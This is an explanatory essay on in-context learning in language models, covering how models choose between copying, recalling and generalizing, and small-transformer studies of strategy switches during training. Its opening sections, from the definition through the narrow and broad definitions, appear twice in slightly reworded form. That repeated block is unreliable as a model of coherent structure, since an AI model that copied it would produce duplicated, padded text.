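# In-context learning and strategy switching in language models, and what they mean for consistent behaviour

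## What is in-context learning, and what counts as a strategy?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its predictions depend on the text it is given and on its weights, which are numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. In-context learning is any change in a model's predictions that comes from the given text while the weights stay the same. For example, a model given "cat → chat, dog → chien, bread →" will usually continue with "pain", the French word for bread, although nobody trained it on that particular list.

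A language model can often get from the text to an answer in more than one way. It may recognize a task from its training, copy a similar example, or work out a new rule. Anyone who tests a model on one task and then relies on it for another assumes that it will use the same method both times. If the method changes, the test is a poor guide to the second task, even though the model's weights have not changed.

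### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that a person or a program sends to a model. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the model's own earlier output. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so the model writes even a long essay one token at a time.

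The software usually chooses the next token by sampling, which means picking at random according to each token's probability. A token with probability 0.7 is picked about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, such as "cat → chat" above. A prompt with *n* demonstrations is *n*-shot, so the translation list is a two-shot prompt and a bare instruction is zero-shot.

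### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

In-weights learning is the process by which a model stores information in its weights during training. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the text that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) describes in-weights learning as slow and needing many examples, whereas in-context learning can work from a handful. In-context learning is also temporary, since the demonstrations stop having an effect once they are removed from the context.

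The same information can have quite different effects depending on whether it is in a model's context or its training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences that each gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description. The model had to pick the name when given only the description. With all the sentences in its context, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning (further training) on the same sentences, its accuracy was near zero, because it tended to pick names that had appeared as the thing to predict during training. The gap was smaller in tests with nonsense words, and fine-tuned models beat chance on reversed questions like these when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge.

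Most language models use a network design called the transformer. A transformer block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a layer that processes the result. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that running a block with a context is equivalent to running it without the context but with a small change to the second layer's weights. The stored weights stay the same, so in-context learning still differs from training in what the model keeps. But that difference doesn't necessarily mean the two compute in unrelated ways.

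### A narrow definition and a broad one

The narrow definition comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 received an instruction, some demonstrations of a task, or both, and completed further cases "simply by predicting what comes next". Few-shot prompts typically contained as many demonstrations as would fit, which was 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt.

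One trivia question rarely contains the answer to another, so those demonstrations presumably helped in some other way, perhaps by showing what kind of answer was wanted. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes one it already knows, and used the same term for both.

Much of the research that followed studied only lists of inputs and outputs. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that such lists are a small part of the subject. Their definition compares two ideal predictors. One is given the whole sequence so far, and the other is given only the current item and its position. If the first can achieve a lower expected loss (the penalty for poor predictions), predicting the sequence well requires some kind of in-context learning. Including position excludes the trivial case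 of a sequence that is the same every time.

By this standard, in-context learning includes following an instruction and adapting to a conversation or a role, as when a prompt attributes the next words to a "masterful French translator". It also includes getting the verb right in "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", where "feed" has to agree with "Boys", four words earlier.

One objection to this definition of in-context learning is that it is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. Lampinen and colleagues are somewhat sympathetic, but reply that a model that reads a truly new definition and then uses it to answer questions has surely learned something, and that the simpler cases differ from this one by small steps. I think a better argument for the broad view, at least for practical users, is that the different kinds of adaptation can interfere with one another.

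## What is in-context learning, and what counts as a strategy?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its predictions depend on the text it is given and on its weights, which are numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. In-context learning is any change in a model's predictions that comes from the given text while the weights stay the same. For example, a model that reads "cat → chat, dog → chien, bread →" will usually continue with "pain", French for "bread", although nobody trained it on that list.

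A model can often get from the text to an answer in more than one way. It may recognize a task from its training, copy a similar example, or work out a new rule. Anyone who tests a model on one task and then relies on it for another is assuming that it will use the same method both times. If the method changes, the test is a poor guide to the second task, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

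### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that a person or a program sends to a model. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the model's own earlier output. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so even a long essay is produced one token at a time.

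The software usually picks each token by sampling, which means choosing at random with more probable tokens weighted more heavily, so a token with probability 0.7 is picked about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

A demonstration is a worked example placed in the prompt, such as "cat → chat" above. A prompt with *n* demonstrations is *n*-shot, so the translation list is a two-shot prompt and a bare instruction is zero-shot.

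### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

In-weights learning stores information in a model's weights during training. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the text that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, describe this as slow learning that needs many examples, whereas in-context learning can work from a handful. In-context learning is also temporary, and its effect ends when the demonstrations are removed.

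The same information can affect a model differently depending on whether it appears in the context or in the training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used sentences that each gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, and tested whether a model could pick the name from the description alone. With all the sentences in its context, the model was almost always right. After simple fine-tuning (further training) on the same sentences, its accuracy was near zero, because it preferred names it had been trained to predict. The gap was smaller when the sentences compared nonsense words, and fine-tuned models beat chance at inferring relations in reverse when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge.

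A mathematical result also complicates the distinction between in-context learning and training. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) studies the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a layer that processes the result. The paper shows that running the block with a context is equivalent to running it without the context but with a small change to the second layer's weights. The stored weights stay the same, so the two kinds of learning still differ in what the model keeps, but this doesn't imply that they compute in unrelated ways.

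### A narrow definition and a broad one

The narrow definition of in-context learning comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The researchers gave the model an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and it then completed further cases of the task "simply by predicting what comes next". Few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

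One trivia question rarely contains the answer to another, so the gain from those demonstrations presumably came from something else, perhaps from showing what kind of answer was wanted. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes one it already knows, and used the same term for both.

Much of the research that followed studied only lists of inputs and outputs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that such lists are a small part of in-context learning. Their definition compares an ideal predictor that sees the whole sequence so far with one that sees only the current item and its position. If the first can achieve a lower expected loss (the penalty for poor predictions), predicting the sequence well requires some kind of in-context learning. The second predictor is given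 the position to exclude the trivial case of a sequence that is the same every time.

By this standard, following an instruction is in-context learning. Adapting to a conversation or a role also counts, as when a prompt attributes the next words to a "masterful French translator". So does choosing the correct verb form in "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", where "feed" has to agree with "Boys", four words earlier.

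One could object that a definition this wide hardly excludes anything, and Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with that objection. They reply that a model which reads a truly new definition and then uses it to answer questions has surely learned something, and that the simpler cases differ only slightly from this one. They also argue, more practically, that different kinds of adaptation may interfere with one another. For example, a model might ignore unusual demonstrations because of an older association between the labels and the task, and a researcher who studies only demonstrations could easily miss that. Later work also uses the wider sense. *Nested Learning* (2025) applies the term to any ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats few-shot learning as one part of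 a broader range.

### What makes two strategies different

A strategy is a procedure that produces an answer from a context. Two procedures count as the same strategy if they give the same answer for every possible input, even if they work differently internally. Otherwise, they are different strategies.

Take an invented prompt that labels film reviews, with the usual labels swapped and no explanation:

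> "Two hours I will never get back." → positive
> "A superb cast and a script to match." → negative
> "Dull from the first scene to the last." → positive
> "I laughed until I cried." →

The last review is clearly favourable, so a model that recalls ordinary sentiment answers "positive", while one that follows the demonstrations answers "negative". With normal labels, both would answer "positive".

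| Labels in the demonstrations | Answer from recalling ordinary sentiment | Answer from following the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | positive | positive |
| Swapped | positive | negative |

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports label-swapping tests of this kind on real models, with results that depended on model size. The swap is meant to show which strategy a model is using, and neither answer is correct in itself. If the prompt's writer mixed up the labels by accident, "positive" is probably the more useful reply.

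The answer "negative" shows that the demonstrations determined the prediction, but not how the model used them. It could have worked out that the labels are reversed, or it could have found the most similar review (the one about the superb cast) and copied its label. Telling these two strategies apart requires a different input.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task from made-up words. Each prompt defines endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", gives examples of three of the four combinations of size and number, and tests the fourth. In one prompt, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*, and the closest example is "big one zud = zud-or-um". Asked for "big many wug", a model that applies the definitions produces *wug-or-nak*, while a model that copies the closest example's endings produces *wug-or-um*. The endings change with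 every prompt, so memorizing them doesn't help.

Of the 17 models that Yang and colleagues tested, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two candidates' combined probability, eight gave it 30% or less, and three fell in between. So a strategy can partly determine an answer, and a model may be split between two strategies.

### What a strategy switch is, and what resembles one

A strategy switch is a change in which strategy determines the answer, caused by a change in context or by further training. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, produced a clear case without changing the model's weights. Their prompts contradicted simple facts about colour. Some stated that the grass "is definitely purple", while others presented the same false claim as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed the context 90% of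 the time with the confident wording and 14% of the time with the rumour.

Whether a model has switched strategies depends on which strategies are being compared, in this case following the context and following memory. The same behaviour can fairly be described as a single strategy of trusting a claim to the extent that the prompt presents it as reliable, because any two strategies and a rule for choosing between them make up one larger strategy. A switch is not necessarily a fault, since it is sensible to discount a rumour that grass is purple.

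Random variation can look like a switch of strategy. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.6 and "positive" 0.4, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time even though the strategy hasn't changed. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully remove this variation on ordinary servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical.

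How much this matters depends on what one measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, while repeated runs of the same model and prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repetition 34%. Someone who ran each prompt once and counted ideas could therefore mistake noise for an effect of the wording. Evidence that a model has switched strategy has to come from many runs, as a change in how often it gives each answer.

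Lack of skill is harder to rule out. A model that answers "positive" in the film example may be able to follow swapped labels but not be doing so, or it may be unable to follow them under any prompt. Only in the first case could a change of context produce a switch. Yang and colleagues found signs of inability in the Pythia models, an open family that mostly copied. They took the models' internal state at the word naming the requested value and replaced it with the state from a prompt that asked for the other value. If the prompt already contained the newly requested combination, the models moved towards that form, so the request did affect their output. But they rarely produced the form if they had to build it themselves. In a separate experiment on another small model, training that suppressed attention to the copied ending didn't produce the right form either, so that model apparently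 had no better strategy to fall back on.

A change in output format can be mistaken for a change in strategy. If a model writes "unfavourable" where the scoring program accepts only "negative", the program marks the answer wrong even though the strategy is the same. Sometimes a model reproduces the format without giving an answer. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), models were told to put their answer in a box, with the word ANSWER as a placeholder, and some returned the box with the placeholder still in it. The study counts these responses separately from answers with no box, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two faults. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording to scoring rules that reject correct answers.

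### Why accuracy alone cannot reveal the strategy

Accuracy is the share of answers that match an answer key. On normally labelled film reviews, recalling sentiment and following the demonstrations produce the same answers and therefore the same accuracy. Testing on a thousand more such reviews would not distinguish the two strategies.

The prompt with swapped labels distinguishes the strategies better, provided that answers are scored against the swapped labels. A model that follows the demonstrations perfectly then scores 100%, one that guesses scores about 50%, and one that recalls ordinary sentiment scores close to zero. The score is informative because the strategies give different answers on the chosen inputs.

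Another option is a test that a model can solve from only one source of information. Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. In some sequences, the character to be labelled also appeared among the examples, so the network could get its label from either the context or its weights, and a correct answer didn't show which it had used. They therefore added two tests. One used unfamiliar characters with newly assigned labels, which the network could get only from the context. The other used familiar characters that were missing from the context, so the network had to rely on its weights.

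Researchers can also ask a model to state the rule behind its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about abstract concepts. On text versions of the puzzles, the best models often gave rules narrower than the intended ones, so their accuracy overstated their grasp of the concepts. On image versions, accuracy fell sharply, but a substantial share of the stated rules still captured the right idea. However, a stated rule is itself an output and may not describe the procedure that produced the answer.

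A more exact method is available when a strategy can be written as a formula. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared the probabilities that small trained networks gave to each possible next item with those that idealized predictors would give. This method doesn't require access to the weights, and it can distinguish two strategies that favour the same answer but give it different probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.6.

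## Why does a network learn more than one way of using its context?

To write a strategy as a formula, researchers have to know what process produced the data. Nobody knows that for the text used to train a large language model, so several groups have trained small transformers on artificial data whose rules they set. These networks learned several strategies for the same task, and the strategy that best described their answers changed during training.

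### Four strategies for one task

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process that moves between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. In a weather chain, a sunny day might lead to another sunny day 90% of the time and a rainy day to a sunny one 50% of the time, whatever the weather was earlier in the week. The transition matrix is a table of these probabilities. Each chain in the experiment had ten states, so its matrix had ten rows of ten probabilities, drawn at random.

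Each run used a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 training chains. For every training sequence, the program picked one chain from the set and ran it for 512 steps. The network received the states but no label identifying the chain. Sequences almost never repeated, but the same chains generated them throughout training.

A network can predict such sequences by storing the training chains in its weights, working out from the context which one is running, and using that chain's probabilities. Park and colleagues call this retrieval. It can also estimate the probabilities from the context alone, which they call inference. Either approach can use counts of single states or counts of how often one state has followed another, so there are four strategies in total.

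| Strategy | Probability that the next state is *j*, if the present state is *i* |
|---|---|
| Single-state inference | (times *j* has appeared) / (states read so far) |
| Pair inference | (1 + moves from *i* to *j*) / (10 + moves out of *i*) |
| Single-state retrieval | average of the training chains' probabilities for *i* → *j*, weighted by how well each chain fits the single states |
| Pair retrieval | the same average, weighted by how well each chain fits the moves |

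The added 1 and 10 in pair inference have the same effect as counting every possible move once in advance, so a move the network hasn't seen doesn't get a probability of zero.

Retrieval weights each chain by its frequency in the training data multiplied by a likelihood, then scales the weights to add up to 1. In pair retrieval, the likelihood is the product of the chain's probabilities for every move in the context. In single-state retrieval, it is the product of the long-run shares of time that the chain spends in each of the states that appeared. Both methods then predict from the chains' full transition matrices.

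The strategies can make very different predictions from a very regular sequence. Suppose the context repeats 0, 1, 2 thirty times, ending in 2. Single-state inference gives 0, 1 and 2 a probability of one third each. Pair inference counts 29 moves out of state 2, all to state 0, so it gives state 0 a probability of (1 + 29) / (10 + 29), or about 0.77. Pair retrieval predicts from the training chain with the most similar moves, but a randomly drawn chain is very unlikely to follow such a regular cycle.

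Park and colleagues gave a repeating 0, 1, 2 pattern to one network at different stages of training. At an early stage, its predictions didn't depend on the last state, as with single-state inference. Later, it continued the pattern with 100% accuracy, as with pair inference. After more training, accuracy fell back to one third, because the network continued the sequence as the nearest training chain would.

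### Telling the strategies apart

A single odd sequence doesn't show which strategy a network generally uses, so the researchers devised two tests. In the first, they shuffled the states in the context, which keeps the count of each state the same but destroys the information about which state follows which. If the predictions became much worse, the network must have relied on pairs of consecutive states.

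In the second test, the researchers looked for traces of the training chains. They drew a new set of chains, as large as the training set, and one more chain that belonged to neither set. They gave the network a sequence from this last chain and reconstructed a transition matrix from its predictions. If the network only does inference, the matrix should be about equally close to both sets. A matrix closer to the training chains is a sign of retrieval.

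Together the tests divided the runs into four regions, one for each strategy. Networks trained on few chains ended with retrieval and those trained on many ended with inference, at least during the experiment. Networks used single states before they used pairs. With 64 chains, the network started with single-state inference, then switched abruptly to pair inference after roughly 600 training steps, which greatly improved its predictions for new chains. After about 1,000 steps, pair retrieval slowly began to replace pair inference. The network's predictions kept improving for the training chains but got worse for new ones.

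A network can also be between strategies. Park and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce each network's predictions as a weighted sum of the four:

> network's prediction ≈ *w*₁ × single-state inference + *w*₂ × pair inference + *w*₃ × single-state retrieval + *w*₄ × pair retrieval

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The fit was close throughout, with a squared error of around 0.001, rising to about 0.005 where one strategy was replacing another. To test whether the close fit came merely from having adjustable weights, the researchers added four arbitrary predictors, including one that always gave state 0 a probability of 1, and the fit assigned these almost no weight. The researchers fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, but the weights also largely predicted how well the network would do on new chains, including the late decline.

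A sum that matches the output doesn't prove that the network contains four separate procedures. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for them directly in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They reproduced the four stages in a similar network, then replaced the signal on each connection between components with its average value, one connection at a time, to find which connections mattered. They found that each strategy used a different circuit, which is a set of components that together produce a behaviour.

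Pair inference and pair retrieval differ in mechanism as well as behaviour. In both circuits, the first attention layer combines each state with the one before it. For pair inference, the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the present state and reads off what came next, an arrangement known as an induction head. For pair retrieval, the second layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and builds a summary of the chain, which the rest of the network uses to recover the stored probabilities.

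### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

The distinction between retrieval and inference also applies to tasks that don't involve Markov chains. Wurgaft and colleagues describe it using two idealized predictors, one memorizing and one generalizing. Both use Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior (the probability of each possibility before any evidence) and revises it as evidence comes in. They differ only in the prior. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, so it treats the present task as one of those and uses the context to identify which. The generalizing predictor's prior covers the whole range from which the training tasks came, so it can estimate the present task from the context even if that task wasn't seen in training.

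Their simplest task is drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. In a small invented example, training uses two urns equally often, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. The context shows 20 draws, 12 of them red.

The memorizing predictor compares how probable these draws are under each urn:

> 80% urn: 0.8¹² × 0.2⁸
>
> 20% urn: 0.2¹² × 0.8⁸
>
> ratio: (0.8 / 0.2)¹²⁻⁸ = 4⁴ = 256

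The 80% urn is 256 times as likely as the 20% urn, so its probability is 256/257, or about 0.996. The predicted probability of red is then (256/257) × 0.8 + (1/257) × 0.2, or about 0.798.

The generalizing predictor initially treats every proportion of red as equally likely. With two kinds of ball, Bayes' rule then reduces to adding one imaginary draw of each kind to the count. The probability of red is (12 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 13/22, or about 0.59.

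| Red draws | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With 16 red draws out of 20, which is typical of the 80% urn, the two predictors nearly agree, and the memorizing one is slightly better because it gives exactly 0.80. Sequences from the training urns therefore distinguish the strategies poorly. The last three rows use a new urn with 60% red balls. As the context grows, the generalizing predictor approaches 0.60, while the memorizing predictor moves away from it because it puts more and more weight on the training urn that fits the draws better, even though neither training urn is correct.

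Wurgaft and colleagues tested three kinds of task and varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 4,096. The urn task used 8, 12 or 16 kinds of ball. The second task was linear regression, in which the context gives pairs of inputs and outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the input's components plus noise. The memorizing predictor averages over the sets of weights used in training, giving more influence to those that fit the context. The generalizing predictor uses ridge regression, a standard method that estimates new weights from the data while keeping them from growing too large. The third task was classification, in which each item in the context has one of two labels and the network has to label a noisy version of one of these items. The memorizing predictor compares the noisy item with those stored from training, and the generalizing predictor compares it with those in the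 context.

To locate a trained network between the two predictors, the researchers used a measure called relative distance:

> relative distance = ½ × (1 + (distance from generalizing − distance from memorizing) / distance between the two predictors)

It is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. Suppose a network gives red a probability of 0.75 in the example with 12 red draws. Using plain differences, it is 0.16 from the generalizing predictor and 0.05 from the memorizing one, and the two predictors are 0.21 apart. The relative distance is ½ × (1 + 0.11/0.21), or about 0.76. (For the urns, the researchers used a measure designed for comparing whole sets of probabilities.)

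All three tasks showed the same pattern. Networks came to match the memorizing predictor when there were few training tasks and the generalizing predictor when there were many. With an intermediate number, they started close to the generalizing predictor and moved towards the memorizing one as training continued.

### Why training favours one strategy and then the other

This pattern is puzzling because the memorizing predictor is by construction the best possible one for the training tasks, so we might expect a network optimized only for those tasks to learn nothing else.

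Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complex, since it needs a table of every training urn. The generalizing predictor needs only a short formula, which stays the same length for two urns or four thousand. The researchers assume that training favours simple solutions at first and gives more weight to loss as data accumulates. They express the balance as a single number:

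> *η* = *γ* × *N*^(1−*α*) × (loss advantage of memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing)

*N* is the number of training steps. The constant *α* describes how the benefit of further training diminishes, *γ* sets the scale, and *β*, which appears in the complexity term, determines how heavily complexity counts. The memorizing predictor's share of the prediction is 1 / (1 + e^(−*η*)), and the generalizing predictor's share is the rest. When *η* is zero, the shares are equal, and the network in the urn example would give red a probability of about 0.70.

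Early in training *N* is small, so complexity matters more than loss and the generalizing predictor gets most of the weight. The memorizing predictor's loss advantage grows with *N* until it outweighs the extra complexity, and the network switches to memorizing. With more training tasks, the table is longer and the switch comes later. The theory predicts that this delay grows faster than the number of tasks. The researchers trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, but to observe the switch they used 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512.

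A predictor's true complexity is the length of the shortest program that does the same job, which is impossible to compute. The researchers instead compressed each predictor's code and stored data with standard software and measured the size of the result. With only three constants fitted for each configuration, the theory explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions in linear regression, and it agreed with the network 92% of the time in classification. The researchers fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks and kept the rest for checking.

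That is strong evidence that the formula describes these networks well, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The researchers acknowledge that compressed file size may be a poor guide to what is hard for a transformer to implement. The theory also doesn't apply to the very start of training, and its tests covered only sequences from the training tasks. At the two largest numbers of urns, the switch came later than predicted.

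The effect of network size fits the explanation. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the network's processing layers, it memorized more, and the fitted penalty for complexity fell. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before pair inference appeared. In these experiments, larger networks trained with the same total computation were therefore less likely to generalize to new tasks.

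### Is there a number of tasks above which generalization lasts?

Task diversity is the number of different tasks used in training. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues popularized the idea of a diversity threshold with regression experiments in which networks memorized below a certain number of tasks and generalized above it. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that such a threshold remains when the training tasks have more structure, and that its position doesn't depend on which tasks are used for testing.

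It is less clear whether a network above the threshold generalizes permanently or just takes longer to memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks their networks kept drifting slowly towards the memorizing predictor, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had concluded. On this view, the threshold measured in an experiment depends partly on when the researchers stopped training. However, the formula implies that the switch may never come if there are so many training tasks that both predictors give almost the same answers, because memorizing then has hardly any loss advantage.

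Gibson and colleagues offer evidence for two thresholds in the Markov chain task. The lower one depends on which circuits form first. Below it, the retrieval circuits form first, so the network never goes through a stage in which it generalizes well. Above it, the pair inference circuit forms first. The upper threshold depends on how much the network can store. Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes for a while and then memorizes. The length of the period of generalization was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the upper threshold, so halving that distance made the period about four times as long. Above the upper threshold, the network apparently can't store and recover the chains reliably, and the researchers hypothesize that it generalizes indefinitely.

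Other small models also generalize first and memorize later. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives this order mathematically for artificial documents built from a fixed number of topics, and finds that the model generalizes for longer when there are more topics. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports that a network gradually lost in-context learning on a classification task it could also solve by memorizing.

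Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, propose a different explanation, in which the two strategies don't really compete. They studied kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. A kernel machine can't develop new internal features or circuits, but when trained on the linear regression task, it still generalized first and then memorized.

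Their analysis treats what the machine learns as a polynomial, a sum of terms of increasing degree. With little data, it learns only the average of the training tasks. With more, it learns the terms up to the third degree, which together approximate ridge regression and so work for new tasks. It learns the higher-degree terms last, and these pull each prediction towards the nearest training task. In this account, the generalizing solution is the memorizing one without its higher-degree terms.

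The higher-degree terms depend on details of the training tasks' distribution beyond its average and spread. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has no such details. Turnbull and Simon therefore argue that generalization depends on how Gaussian the set of training tasks is, not on how many tasks it contains. They tested this by removing the higher-order details from the tasks used to train transformers while keeping the number of tasks the same, and memorization came much later.

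This result shows that a network could lose its ability to generalize without any competition between circuits. It doesn't rule out competing circuits in transformers, which Gibson and colleagues found in the Markov chain task. But it weakens the idea that the number of tasks is what matters. So does an experiment by Park and colleagues in which each chain had only two states and was therefore easy to store. Even with 2,048 chains, pair inference didn't become the dominant strategy.

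### Strategies that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that two strategies were more closely connected than competition between separate circuits would suggest. They trained a two-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters, much as Chan and colleagues had done. Each sequence contained two labelled images, followed by a third to be labelled. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two, usually in a different person's handwriting. Each of the 12,800 characters kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the matching example or recall it from its weights.

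To find out which the network was doing, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, as in the film-review example. Copying then gave one label and the stored association gave the other. Early in training the network mostly copied. Later it gave the two answers about equally often, and by the end it almost always gave the label it had learned in training.

The network's late strategy was a hybrid, though it initially looked like in-weights learning had replaced in-context learning. The network used the stored association to select a label, but only from the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When neither the matching character nor its label appeared in the context, the network did barely better than chance. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 50% for guessing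 between the two labels.

With this change, the network becomes less able to follow a context that conflicts with its training data or goes beyond it. Researchers commonly call this the fading, or transience, of in-context learning, but the network still learns from its context in the broad sense of the term. The hybrid strategy depends on which labels are present in the context, and a memorizing predictor uses the context to identify the task.

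The circuits for copying and for the hybrid strategy share the same second layer. In copying, the first layer adds information about the preceding image to each label. The second layer then finds the label whose image matches the one to be labelled and copies that label to the output. In the hybrid strategy, the first layer no longer attends to the preceding image, so each label carries information only about itself. The second layer still finds the matching label and copies it, but it now matches image to label using what the network learned in training.

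The researchers confirmed this by combining parts of the network from different stages of training. Giving earlier versions the second layer from the end of training barely changed their behaviour, except in versions from the initial period, when the network had learned little. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped the change from copying to the hybrid strategy, so the first layer was responsible for the switch.

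Sharing a layer also helped copying develop. In a separate run, the researchers changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only copying would work. The network learned very slowly on this data, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a completed ordinary run.

That second layer came from a network that had gone through a copying stage, which might have explained the result. So the researchers trained another network on sequences that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and transplanted its second layer instead. This worked if they took the layer between roughly 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Before that it was too undeveloped, and after that it was probably too specialized. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, further training on ordinary data didn't bring copying back. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition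 "coopetition".

They summarized it in a small mathematical model of the loss:

> loss = (error of copying + *μ*) × (error of hybrid) + *α* × (overlap)

The two strategies' errors depend partly on shared quantities, which represent the second layer. The overlap term penalises having both versions of the first layer at once. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula.) Copying develops faster because its version of the first layer is simpler. If *μ* is zero, eliminating either strategy's error makes the product zero, so the faster strategy can remain. If *μ* is greater than zero, perfect copying still leaves some loss, and training eventually favours the hybrid.

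The model suggested that copying would last if whatever made it less accurate than the hybrid were removed. Copying is less accurate because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid matches a drawing to a fixed label. When the researchers made the matching example in the context identical to the image to be labelled, copying no longer faded. A 12-layer network gave a similar result, but the evidence there is weaker because copying had only partly faded on the ordinary data by the end of the run.

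The two kinds of learning also compete in a simpler network. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) breaks down the weights of a two-layer transformer and finds that learning is concentrated in four directions. Three of them together produce in-context learning, and the fourth produces in-weights learning.

### Can the strategy change while the weights stay the same?

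These experiments used small networks and artificial data, and most of the switches happened during training. In a finished language model, only the context can cause a switch, and there is less evidence for that kind of switch in small networks.

The clearest examples come from Park and colleagues, who varied the length of the context given to trained networks. As the context grew, a network trained for a long time on 32 chains first got worse at predicting a new chain, then better. They attribute this to a change of strategy. With a short context, the network mostly used pair retrieval and settled on the wrong training chain, but as the context grew it relied more on single-state inference, which doesn't depend on the training chains.

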